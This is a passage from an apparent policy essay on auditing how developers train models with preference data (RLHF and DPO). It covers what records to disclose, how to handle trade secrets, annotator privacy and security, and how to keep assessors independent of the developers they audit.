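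The argument is strongest for claims about how a developer trained its model. An assessor can't establish by querying the model which version of the instructions the annotators followed, or that one model wrote every chosen response. For claims about behaviour, an assessor with many documents still has to query the model to find out what it does, and the simulated audits by Goyal, Cen and Ho showed that more access is not always the best use of an assessor's time.

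#### A list of records to disclose

An earlier paper gives a more specific list. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues asked developers that use RLHF to disclose:

- the pretraining process and its data, which may introduce biases
- how they selected and trained the annotators
- how they chose the examples that annotators judged
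- the type of feedback, such as comparisons or ratings
- their quality checks, and how consistently annotators agreed
- the reward model's loss function, how it treats disagreement, and the results of tests on it
- tests of the final model, audits, expected failures and plans for dealing with them

Most of this list applies to DPO unchanged. DPO has no separate reward model, but the DPO loss is the direct counterpart of the reward model's loss function, and a developer can test the implicit reward on held-out pairs. For DPO, the list should also include the reference checkpoint and the run's settings.

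The list was meant for disclosure. An assessor would use it to decide which claims to check against the underlying files, because a description of quality checks does not prove that anyone carried them out.

### Objections and safeguards

#### Trade secrets

Preference data is expensive, and a competitor who obtained it could train on it immediately. Annotator instructions also reveal what a company has learned about getting good labels. xAI made a trade-secret argument when it sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, which requires companies to disclose far less than the data itself.

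The objection is much stronger against publication than against confidential inspection. Casper and colleagues note that auditors in other industries routinely see secrets under contract. They suggest that assessors work at the developer's premises or through an interface that allows deeper analysis without letting them download the model. Illinois permits similar on-site reviews.

A drawback of supervised access is that nobody else can repeat the assessor's work. But if the developer published hashes of its files when training ended, a second assessor could at least confirm that the files are the ones the first assessor saw.

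Where data vendors' terms stand in the way, developers could write an exception for confidential audits into new contracts.

#### Annotator privacy

The votes most useful to an assessor are also the most sensitive, because identifiers linked to profiles can expose a person's opinions on religion or politics. Removing names may not prevent this. The PRISM dataset averages only 20 participants per country of birth, so knowing that country and an age could be enough to identify someone.

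Assessors seldom need to know annotators' identities. The developer can replace names with random codes that stay the same across a person's votes, while the vendor keeps the key. These codes are enough to measure how often annotators contradict themselves and whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted. To compare groups, the assessor can run the calculation on site and take away only results for groups above a minimum size. However, this would exclude the smallest minorities, who are most likely to be outvoted when votes are pooled.

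#### Security

Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so every extra copy adds risk. Preference data for safety training can also be dangerous, because some rejected responses may contain the instructions the developer wants the model to withhold.

One solution is for the assessor to send code to the developer, which runs it on the real files and returns the results. The assessor could get CHES scores or log-ratios for every pair this way without seeing the weights. But the developer would control the computers and could run the code on a different checkpoint. To rule that out, the assessor would have to watch the run or check the files against hashes published earlier. Chemical or biological material may also require an assessor with a security clearance, which would limit who could do the audit.

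None of these safeguards justifies refusing all access to preference records. A developer could show an assessor the annotators' instructions, the DPO settings and the training loss under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, because they contain no weights and usually no personal data.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Deeper access makes the assessor's independence more important, because readers can't check conclusions drawn from confidential files. Illinois bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the result. The auditor must also disclose conflicts of interest in its report. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep the client has some reason to be lenient.

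The White House accord has no comparable rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter accreditation, but the criticism is fair. One of Desai's examples is a firm that evaluates controls it helped to design. In preference training, the equivalent would be a data vendor that audits its own labels.

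An assessor who takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. For the GPT-5 evaluation, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Developers can legitimately check reports for secrets, but a reader can't tell whether such a review also softened the findings. A contract could limit the developer to removing specific confidential facts and let the assessor mark each removal.

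The contract should also let the assessor publish a list of the records it requested and how the developer responded to each request. For example, the assessor could write, "We requested the preference pairs and received a sample of 500 chosen by the company." This would reveal no trade secret, and readers could use it to judge how far to trust a conclusion about the whole dataset.
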